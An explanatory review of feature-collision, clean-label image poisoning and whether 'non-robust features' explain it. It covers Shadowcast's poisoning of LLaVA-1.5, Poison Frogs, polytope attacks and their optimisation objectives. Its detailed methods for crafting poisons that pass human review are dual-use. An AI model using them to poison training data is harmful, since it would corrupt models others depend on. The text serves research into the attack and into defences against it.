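# Non-robust features as an explanation of feature-collision image poisons

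## How a feature-collision poison works and what needs explaining

A feature-collision poison is a training image that looks like one thing to a person but that a neural network represents almost exactly like something else. An attacker makes one by slightly changing the pixels of an ordinary picture, then slips it into data that someone else will use to train a model. Researchers described colliding images in 2015 and were using them to poison training data by 2018, but they still disagree about why such small changes are enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation, which is that image models rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right answer well but that a tiny change to the pixels can disrupt.

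In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) on a few dozen poisoned image-caption pairs among several thousand clean ones. Each poisoned pair was a photograph of a dashboard's low-fuel light with a caption about a low-fuel light. The researchers had shifted the photograph's colour values, none by more than 8 levels out of 255, so that the numbers the network computes from it were close to those it computes from a photograph of a check-engine light. Anyone checking the pair would pass it, because the caption is true and the picture looks normal. After training, the model tended to describe unaltered photographs of check-engine lights as low-fuel lights.

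The poison looks like concept A (low fuel) and has a true caption for A, but the model later makes mistakes on pictures of concept B (check engine), which nobody has to tamper with.

### Encoders and embeddings

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other models to use. The embedding may be one vector for the whole image or one vector for each small patch. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the open vision-language model that Xu and colleagues poisoned. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder's output passes through a small two-layer network into the language model, which never receives the pixels themselves. If two pictures had identical embeddings, the language model could not distinguish them.

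LLaVA-1.5's encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained two networks side by side, one for images and one for text, on 400 million images paired with captions. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes how similar every image embedding is to every caption embedding. It then adjusts both networks so that each image matches its own caption better than the other 32,767, and each caption its own image. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a scaling number that the networks also learn, the loss for image i is

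−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The loss falls when the right caption's similarity to the image rises or a wrong caption's drops. Anything in the pixels that helps pick out the right caption lowers the loss, whether or not a person could see it. No term in the formula rewards the encoder for giving two nearly identical pictures nearly identical embeddings.

### Poisons with true labels

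Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a small number of chosen inputs. Targeted poisoning is simple for an attacker who controls the labels. If the attacker labels enough photographs of check-engine lights as "low fuel", the model learns the wrong label. This attack is easy to explain, and a person checking the data could notice the mislabelled photographs.

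Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "clean-label" in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* for attacks in which every poison carries the label an honest expert would give it. Because the labels are correct, the false association can only enter through the pixels, through the difference between what a person sees in an image and what an encoder computes from it. The documented real-world poisonings that NIST lists involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no feature-collision images.

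### The collision objective

Write *a* for the photograph of A, *b* for a photograph of B, *p* for the poison and F for the encoder. The attacker solves

minimise ‖F(p) − F(b)‖₂ over p, subject to ‖p − a‖∞ ≤ ε

The bars with the subscript 2 denote the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. Here it measures how far the poison's embedding is from that of *b*. The bars with the infinity sign denote the max-change norm, which is the largest difference between *p* and *a* in any one colour value. The perturbation budget ε caps that difference. The poison therefore looks like *a* but has an embedding close to that of *b*, and the two photographs need not have anything in common. The formula includes neither the caption nor the language model.

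Shafahi and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the squared Euclidean distance between *p* and *a* instead of the hard cap. This lets a few pixels change a lot if most change very little.

The pixel term is a rough stand-in for the human eye. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted the max-change limit as a natural notion of similarity and added that more comprehensive notions remained to be worked out. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left breaks the limit along every sharp edge, though nobody would notice the shift. However, a picture that stays within a small limit does look like the original, which is all a poison needs the limit to ensure.

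The usual method is projected gradient descent. It starts from *a*, or from a random point within the budget. For every colour value, it computes whether a slight increase or decrease would bring the embedding closer to F(b), and moves the value a small step that way. It sets any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the limit (the "projection"), then repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, looking for errors in a classifier instead of collisions. The results were almost equally good, even though the search might be expected to get stuck on a function so far from smooth and bowl-shaped. The successful changes were also nearly at right angles to one another, so a single picture could be changed in many unrelated ways that caused errors. Random points within the same budget did far less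 damage, which shows that the pattern of the change matters much more than its size.

Embedding distances have no natural unit, so "near" needs a point of comparison. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, solved essentially the same problem on the image classifiers of the day, changing each pixel by at most 10 levels out of 255. They judged nearness against the distances between genuine photographs. The altered picture often became the nearest neighbour of the photograph it was made to match, and it typically lay much closer to that photograph than pictures of the same class lie to their own nearest neighbours.

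The objective is still in use. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes collisions against the frozen encoders inside reward models, which score pictures so that an image generator can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. But a picture can also poison a model without a collision, so an explanation of collisions need not cover every image poison. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) altered only the images, left every text correct, and reached success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. They chose the pixel changes so that a training step on the poison would push the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants.

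### How small the change is

The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 × 336 pixels, each with three colour values, which makes 338,688 numbers. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then allows each number to move by at most 0.031, or 3.1% of the brightness range. If every number moves by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

√338,688 × 8/255 ≈ 582 × 0.0314 ≈ 18.3

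and no change within the budget can be longer. Turning a black block of 10 × 11 pixels white has almost the same length, and anyone would spot it. Spread over the whole picture, the same length is hard to see at all.

The distance between two unrelated pictures is much greater. If all their pixel values differ by a quarter of the brightness range, they are about 145 apart, so an attacker who used the entire budget to move in a straight line from *a* towards *b* would get about an eighth of the way. With the 10 levels that Sabour and colleagues allowed, it would be about a sixth. But near the top of their main test network, their attack reduced the distance to the chosen photograph to 12% of its starting value on average. An explanation has to account for why a change that covers so little of the distance in pixels can cover most of the distance in the embedding.

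### Four questions

It is not obvious why any picture within ε of a low-fuel light should have the embedding of a check-engine light. When Sabour and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, the distance again fell to 12% of its starting value with one kind of random weights, and to 26% with another. Part of the reason may therefore lie in how deep networks are built, whatever the data. A random network has no concept of a fuel light, so a collision there is only a match between two lists of numbers. Even so, the result is a problem for any explanation based only on learned patterns.

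A collision must also reach a particular target, B, whereas causing a classifier error only requires pushing a picture out of its proper class in any direction. The attacker does reach B. In the main test of Sabour and colleagues, on 100 random pairs of pictures, the classifier gave the altered picture the label of the imitated photograph in 95% of cases, though the search did not use labels. It is hard to see how mere instability in encoders would explain this degree of control. Instability would account for errors, because small changes would scatter the embeddings.

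A change made to an image using one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered pictures on average, but usually didn't give them the imitated photograph's label. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. Different encoders produce different embedding spaces, so images that are close in one may not be close in another. Yet Xu and colleagues made poisons with one vision-language model that also worked, though less well, on a second model with a different encoder. An explanation has to account for both why the poisons transfer and why they become less effective when they do.

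The remaining question is why training on the poison teaches the attacker's association. If the encoder stays frozen during training, as LLaVA-1.5's does, the rest of the model receives something close to F(b) together with a text about A, and it learns to answer F(b) with A. This explains the poisoned model's error on the one photograph *b*, but not its errors on the check-engine lights that Xu and colleagues tested and the attacker never used. To explain those, either the collision must have captured something that pictures of B share, or the trained model must generalise broadly from a few points.

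Zhu and colleagues point out that a classifier's boundary can fall between the poison and the target image even when their embeddings are close. The attack is sure to work only if the distance between the two embeddings is smaller than the distance from the poison to that boundary. Shafahi and colleagues observed that if the encoder is also trained, the two embeddings can move apart again.

An explanation may answer some of the four questions but not others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Such a bug could explain why a small change exists, but not why it transfers. A pattern that many encoders learn from similar data would explain transfer much better, but it could not explain what happens in a network with random weights. The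 four questions are therefore a fair test of each proposed account, beginning with those that came before non-robust features.

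## 2013 to 2019: the first explanations and the first collision poisons

Researchers spent years trying to explain why tiny changes fool image classifiers before anyone used such changes as poison. They were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. By 2018 there were at least five explanations, and they are also relevant to collisions, although a collision is a more demanding case.

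### Rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a picture a label they chose, and they found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, classified a row of unrelated pictures as ostriches. So it was clear from the start that an attacker could control the outcome, at least for labels.

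Their tentative explanation was that the errors lie in "pockets" so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near almost every picture. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the comparison with a rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones that gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any test, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

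The pocket explanation also fits badly with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that altered images transfer between networks. They split MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, into two halves with no images in common, and trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. They made altered digits using one of the first two networks and scaled the changes up to a fixed size. The other network trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the altered digits, and the network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors in under 3% of cases. If the pockets were accidents of training, networks trained on different images should have them in different places. Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why the altered digits transferred.

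"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a small change. Multiplied together, the eight limits come to roughly 790,000, which is the upper limit on how much those layers could magnify a change to the pixels. A low limit would have ruled out adversarial examples. This one is high enough to allow a tiny change in the picture to become a large change in the embedding, though it doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

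### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the trouble was not wild irregularity but the reverse: networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Take a model whose output is w·x, meaning that it multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With weights of average size m, the output then shifts by

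εmn

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√n when the weights are of equal size.

For the 336 × 336 colour pictures that LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes, n is 338,688. Suppose every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The aligned change shifts the output by 10.6 and the random one by about 0.018, so the aligned shift is √n, or 582, times as large. The two altered pictures would look much the same, because each value has moved equally far in both. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that random changes within the budget do far less damage than changes found by search.

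Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by treating real networks as if they were linear. They computed the best direction once and took a single step. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, this fooled a simple linear classifier 99.9% of the time and a deeper network 89.4% of the time. Such a crude method shouldn't work so well on a highly irregular function.

Tanay and Griffin objected that although the shift grows with n, so does the ordinary output w·x, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51, and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. The perturbation needed to fool them was equally visible at both sizes. They also built a toy problem in which the left half of every image is noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier trained on it has no adversarial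 examples, because the only way to change its classification of an image is to recolor the right half.

Both sides are partly right. A model that adds up very many faint cues can be both accurate and easy to fool, whereas one that relies on a few strong cues, like the black or white half-image, can't be fooled this way. Suppose that each colour value is on average 0.002 higher for one class and 0.002 lower for the other (about half a brightness level), and otherwise varies at random by about 0.25. A single value is then almost useless for telling the classes apart. But over n independent values, the class difference adds up in proportion to n and the random variation only in proportion to √n. With 338,688 values, a weighted sum puts each class 4.7 standard deviations from the midpoint between them and misclassifies fewer than two images in a million. An attacker who can change each value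 by 0.031 can shift that sum about 16 times as far as the class itself does. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so a real classifier would do worse. Whether image models do rely on faint cues depends on what they learn from data, which can't be determined from n alone.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity more directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and the linear explanation assumes that a picture and its altered version lie on the same piece. The path between them crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but weakens the arithmetic less, since the output can keep rising as the path crosses many edges.

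The linear explanation mainly explains why a small enough change exists. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a reason for transfer, which is that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a direction that fools one fools the others. They made altered digits with a deep network and showed them to a plain linear classifier. Where both erred, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When they altered digits to fool one member of a group of twelve networks, the whole group, voting together, was wrong on 87.9% of them. Averaging over models therefore doesn't remove the errors, which suggests that they don't each come from a quirk of one network. But this account depends on different models learning similar weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues said only that learning algorithms generalise. They left open what in the data makes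 the weights similar. They also studied adversarial training, training a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. For the deeper kind of network, it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary digits. They did not examine whether such training could also teach a model a mistake about some other picture. On reaching a chosen concept, they noted that one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once. A collision has to satisfy hundreds or thousands of such conditions.

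### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own proposal starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Photographs hardly vary at all along some directions. A classifier's boundary can tilt far over in such a direction without misclassifying any actual photograph, because no photographs lie in the region where it would make mistakes. But the tilted boundary passes very close to the data, so a short step in that direction crosses it.

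They calculated that if the variance of images is a million times smaller along one direction than along another, a boundary can tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle while changing the classification of only 0.2% of the data. In experiments with linear classifiers, the worst tilting occurred alongside overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set. Regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions, reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea with the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

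This helps explain collisions, because the encoder may respond strongly to directions in which photographs hardly differ, and the attacker can move along those directions without anyone noticing. Transfer is harder to explain. Two encoders might have the same low-variance directions available, since those belong to the data, but overfitting to different samples should tilt their boundaries differently. The 43% transfer between networks with no training images in common suggests that overfitting is at most part of the explanation. Tanay and Griffin also allowed that even the most accurate linear classifier can be tilted, when the low-variance direction helps it tell the classes apart.

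### Geometry and sample size

All of these accounts treat adversarial examples as a fault that a better model might avoid. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known as "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether any model with even a tiny error rate must have errors close to almost every input. They trained a small network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet a search restricted to the surface of the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

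The reason is that in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Gather all of a model's errors into a single cap around one pole, as far out of the way as possible. If the cap covers even 1% of the surface, it reaches nearly to the equator, and so it is close to most points. With an error rate of μ, the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than about

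Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% this is 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.004 in 338,688.

Photographs are not like points on a sphere, so this result does not settle why adversarial examples exist. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would have allowed errors about five times as far away, so something else was keeping them close. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies even the spheres almost perfectly, including altered points.

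Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), some of whom also worked on Poison Frogs, proved a general result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* If each class fills more than ½·exp(−πε²) of the space of possible images, any classifier can be made to misclassify some images by a perturbation of Euclidean length ε. For ε = 10 that fraction is about 10⁻¹³⁷, but photographs are extremely rare among possible images. If each colour value were confined to half its range by the values around it, a class of 336 × 336 pictures would fill only about 10⁻¹⁰²'⁰⁰⁰ of the space. The guarantee is also weak when the limit applies to each pixel value, as is usual for poisons, instead of to Euclidean length. The team concluded that the main cause is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial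 examples are avoidable when each class keeps to a small enough region, and notes that most work on the subject concerns errors of any kind. A theorem that some error is nearby is little help to an attacker who needs a particular one, such as an image being classified as a check-engine light.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to too little training data. In their simplest model, an image has d values. Each is a signal of size about 1, whose sign depends on the class, plus noise of size up to about d^(1/4). At d = 338,688, the noise can be about 24 times the signal. One labelled image is still enough to build an accurate classifier, with the image itself as the weights, because the signal outweighs the noise when summed over all d values.

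But most of each weight is then noise, and an attacker can exploit the noise as well as the signal. An aligned change shifts the output by about ε × d × d^(1/4), while the class contributes only about d, so the classifier is safe only if ε is below roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging N images shrinks the noise in the weights by √N, so safety against a given ε takes about ε²√d images. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, the number of images needed for robustness therefore grows with √d, which is the same factor of 582 as before.

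They saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained network learned to handle perturbed versions of its training pictures, but it classified only 47% of perturbed test pictures correctly, against about 87% of unperturbed ones. Their proof is also relevant to transfer, because it needs only one perturbation per class and the attacker doesn't have to look at the classifier. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, collisions should fade as training sets grow, but the CLIP encoder that Xu and colleagues fooled had learned from 400 million captioned images. That doesn't refute the explanation, because nobody knows how many photographs would be enough.

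### Poison Frogs

In the work described so far, adversarial training was a way to make models more accurate or harder to fool. In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues asked whether training on a perturbed picture under its true label could instead make a model misjudge another picture, one that nobody had altered. In the notation used above, they chose the poison *p* to minimise

‖F(p) − F(b)‖₂² + β‖p − a‖₂²

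where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the pixels near *a*.

In the easier of its two settings, "Poison Frogs" keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a final linear layer. The encoder was InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, and the final layer learned to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 photographs plus one poison. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The model typically misclassified the target with 99.6% confidence, and its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack also worked every time when the penalty on changes to the poison image was replaced by a limit of 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value.

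Training on the poison changes the boundary in embedding space. The poison sits among the fish but has the label "dog", so to classify it correctly the last layer has to turn its boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. The target lies right beside the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too. This explains the training effect for one photograph, provided that the collision already exists and the last layer fits the poison. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that the layer was bound to fit it here, because 2,048 weights were enough to classify all 1,801 training examples correctly. In general, they did not expect the attack to succeed every time.

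A single poison fails when the whole network is trained. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a small network on CIFAR-10, using a frog image that collided with an airplane image in feature space. Training hardly moved the decision boundary but changed the early layers, so that the poison's embedding went back among the frogs while the airplane's stayed where it was. The poison exploits a weakness in the encoder, and training on it with the correct label repairs that weakness. They noted that this is close to adversarial training.

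To get around the repair, they used about 50 poisons made from different starting pictures and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. About 60% of these attacks got a bird classified as a dog. The boundary still did not move, and this time the network moved the target's embedding to where the poisons were. But a 30% overlay can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels, so this result is poor evidence about what changes of a few levels can do.

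Shafahi and colleagues described the weakness as "imperfections" in the early layers. The repair is consistent with that reading but doesn't establish it, because a network can learn to classify one odd picture correctly without losing whatever general pattern the perturbation had used. The attack failed when they made all the poisons from the same frog, and succeeded only with a variety of starting pictures. This could mean that one weakness is easier to patch than fifty, or that training doesn't readily remove a pattern that is useful for classification.

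### Collisions on unknown encoders

Poison Frogs assumed that the attacker has the victim's encoder. Zhu and colleagues dropped that assumption by making collisions on 18 substitute networks at once and testing them on eight victims, two of which had designs not found among the substitutes. Each victim learned its last layer from 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, including five poisoned ships meant to make it classify a frog as a ship. Plain collisions never succeeded more than half the time on any victim, even when each pixel could change by 10% of the brightness range, or about 25 levels.

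They also noticed that when they forced a picture of a hook to collide with a fish on many networks at once, parts of the fish began to show in the hook, a tail in one case and nearly the whole body in another. They attributed this to the search having too many conditions to satisfy. It is also a hint about what different encoders have in common, since a change that works on one encoder can look like noise, but the change that satisfied many of them looked partly like a fish.

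Their remedy was to give up on exact collisions. A linear layer divides the embedding space with flat boundaries, so if several points fall on the ship side, every point between them does too. Zhu and colleagues proved that this is the only guarantee available. Every linear classifier that labels the poisons p₁, …, p_k "ship" will also label the target *b* "ship" exactly when

F(b) = c₁F(p₁) + … + c_kF(p_k), with every c_j ≥ 0 and the c_j adding up to 1

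The poisons have to surround the target, but none of them needs to be near it. Zhu and colleagues called the method Convex Polytope, after the shape the poisons form. It succeeded in at least nearly half of the attempts against most victims. Against victims that retrained completely, it failed almost every time until they surrounded the target in several layers of the substitutes instead of just the last.

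Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found that the search tended to stop with the target just inside the shape, where a slightly different encoder could put it outside again. They fixed every c_j at 1/k, which places the target at the centre. Together with extra averaging over randomised versions of the substitutes, this raised success by about 7 points with frozen encoders and 27 points with full retraining. They also aimed at the average embedding of five views of a car instead of one. With the same number of poisons, success on views the attacker had never used rose by 16 points. An average keeps what the views share, so this is early evidence that the effect can spread from particular photographs to an object.

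Surrounding the target can tolerate some disagreement between encoders, but it still depends on them agreeing to some extent. When the substitutes and the victims had no training pictures in common, Aghakhani and colleagues succeeded only 20 to 25% of the time, and their method had hardly any advantage over Convex Polytope. Their success on the mixed group of victims also fell from 42.5% to 4.5% when the size of the change was reduced from 10% of the brightness range to 1%, which is between 2 and 3 levels. Shafahi and colleagues had succeeded every time with a change of only 2 levels, but they knew the encoder, used larger pictures and had an easier task.

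By this point, the cause of collisions mattered in practice. If collisions exploit accidents in one encoder's weights, an attacker without that encoder can do little, and a defender can gain a lot by retraining or switching encoders. If they exploit patterns in the data that every good encoder learns, each new substitute encoder helps the attacker find those patterns, and a new encoder trained on similar pictures will be vulnerable to the same poisons. The results up to 2020 fit neither case fully. Poisons carried over to unfamiliar designs, so the encoders shared some weakness, but they carried over much less well when the training pictures differed, which suggests that the weakness comes from the data.

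## 2019: the hypothesis that models use predictive but brittle features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed how training data could make encoders vulnerable. They argued that a classifier trained for accuracy learns non-robust features because these help it label new photographs correctly, and that an adversarial perturbation works by changing these features. If this is right, a feature collision imitates a normally reliable cue, and the encoder responds to it as it would in any other picture.

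### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over all images and their labels, they call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

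E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

In other words, f tends to be positive on one class and negative on the other. They call it γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum runs over every perturbation δ that the budget allows. The attacker picks the worst δ for each image separately, and the feature must still point to the right class on average. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but does not meet the robustness condition for any γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse the prediction.

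Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget. Human perception enters the definitions only through this budget, which researchers choose to match the changes people overlook.

In this framework a classifier adds up weighted features, b + Σ w_f f(x), and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f f(x))]

In the expanded loss, each feature contributes −w_f · E[y · f(x)], the negative of its weight times its usefulness. Raising the weight of any useful feature therefore lowers the loss, regardless of how a perturbation would change that feature. Adversarial training instead averages the loss under the worst perturbation of each input. A positive weight on a non-robust feature then raises the loss, so training reduces that weight.

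The definitions also cover some features that hardly fit the idea. One example, from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, is the sum of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one.

### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues analysed the idea mathematically using simple data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, a bell-shaped spread of points. The two clouds are centred at μ and −μ and share a covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points vary in each direction. Training finds the μ and Σ that make the data most probable, and the resulting classifier assigns an input x to a class by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the values in x vary independently, the weight of each value is its entry in μ divided by its variance. A value that differs only slightly between the classes can therefore get a very large weight if it varies little within each class.

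In a simple example, each image consists of only two values, x₁ and x₂. The two classes have means μ and −μ, where μ = (1, 0.2), and the standard deviations within each class are 1 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂. The classes differ a lot in x₁, but x₁ also varies a lot within each class, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time. The class means differ by only 0.4 in x₂, but x₂ varies little within each class. A classifier that uses both values is right more than 99.99% of the time.

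By the definitions, x₁ is 0.71-useful and x₂ is 0.97-useful. If an attacker can move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.4, the worst perturbation lowers the usefulness of x₁ to 0.42 and that of x₂ to −0.97. At this perturbation limit, x₁ is a robust feature and x₂ is a non-robust one, and most of the classifier's accuracy comes from x₂.

An encoder that divides each value by its standard deviation would be sensible for these data because it makes the classes easy to separate. It puts the class centres at (1, 4) and (−1, −4), which are 8.25 apart, compared with 2.04 in the original images. Shifting x₂ by 0.4 covers a fifth of the distance between the original centres but closes 76% of the gap between their embeddings. Shifting x₁ by 0.4 closes about 1%. Shifting x₂ therefore produces a simple feature collision, in which the altered point keeps the x₁ of its own class, which is the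 difference a person would see, while most of its embedding matches the other class.

Statisticians call the distance after such rescaling the Mahalanobis distance. It treats a difference as large if the data seldom vary that much in that direction, whereas a Euclidean pixel budget treats all directions alike. In their Theorem 1, Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to the mismatch between the two measures. The attacker in the theorem has no fixed budget but pays for the size of the perturbation at a rate C, which has to exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance. For d independent values with variances σ₁², …, σ_d², the attack raises the average loss by

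Σᵢ (Cσᵢ² / (Cσᵢ² − 1))² − d

If the total variance is fixed, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two measures agree up to scale. With C = 500, the attack raises the loss in the two-value example by 24.0, nearly all of it because of x₂. If the same total variance were split equally between x₁ and x₂, the increase would be 0.016.

The theorem proves slightly less than it may seem to, because its loss measures how poorly the fitted distributions account for a perturbed point rather than how often the label changes. The class means do not appear in the formula, so a feature with the same steady value in both classes would add just as much to the loss, even though the classifier ignores it. Perturbations cause wrong answers only when there is a difference between the classes, like the 0.4 in x₂.

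Tanay and Griffin had also pointed to directions in which images hardly vary, but they mainly attributed the weight that classifiers put on those directions to overfitting. Under the 2019 hypothesis, the weight is correct because the features are predictive, and more data would confirm it.

For adversarial training, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the learner still finds the right μ but overestimates the variances. It replaces each σ² by

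σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the classifier treats x₂ as if its standard deviation were 0.34 instead of 0.05. The boundary moves from 0.21 to 0.62 away from the class centres, and accuracy on unperturbed images drops to 92%. Robustness doesn't always have this price. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training settles on one that is accurate and brittle.

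Results about Gaussian data don't always carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a two-class Gaussian problem in which a classifier can reach perfect accuracy after training on data so heavily perturbed that almost all of it is mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. So the model illustrates how the mechanism could work, but only experiments can establish whether photographs contain anything like x₂.

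### A training set made of collisions

Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets, each meant to keep only some of the features of the original images, and looked at what a network trained from scratch could learn from them. They used this indirect method because nobody can list the features of a photograph and check them one by one.

To make the set they called non-robust, D_NR, they began with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10. Its last layer only weighs up the numbers in the layer before it, so everything up to that layer is in effect an encoder, g. For every training image x they drew another training image x₀ at random, whatever its class, and changed the pixels of x₀ to solve

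minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r, starting from x₀

The search took 1,000 steps of Euclidean length 0.1. They stored the result with the label of x.

The formula is the collision objective without its pixel limit, though Ilyas and colleagues did not describe it this way. D_NR is a training set of feature collisions, one for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A new network trained only on D_NR correctly classified 87.7% of ordinary test images.

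They made the robust set, D_R, the same way, except that g came from an adversarially trained classifier. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each by about 2.3 brightness levels.

| Training | Ordinary test images | Perturbed, ε = 0.25 | Perturbed, ε = 0.5 |
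|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| D_NR, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| D_R, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The result for D_R shows that changing only the training images can make a network much more robust. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no component of ordinary training can fully explain a network's lack of robustness, because the same components produce a fairly robust network when the data are different. But training on D_R recovers only part of the robustness of adversarial training. One reason is that the network was more robust on new images made like those in D_R than on ordinary test photographs.

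Ilyas and colleagues also made both sets from random noise instead of photographs. The search turned the noise into something that looked like x when g was the robust encoder, but not when g was the ordinary one. Matching a picture's embedding on an adversarially trained encoder therefore more or less required reproducing the picture. Similarly, the fish became visible in the hook when Zhu and colleagues forced a collision on many encoders at once. Training on the noise-based version of D_NR also gave much lower accuracy, 45.6% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that its pictures were too unlike photographs.

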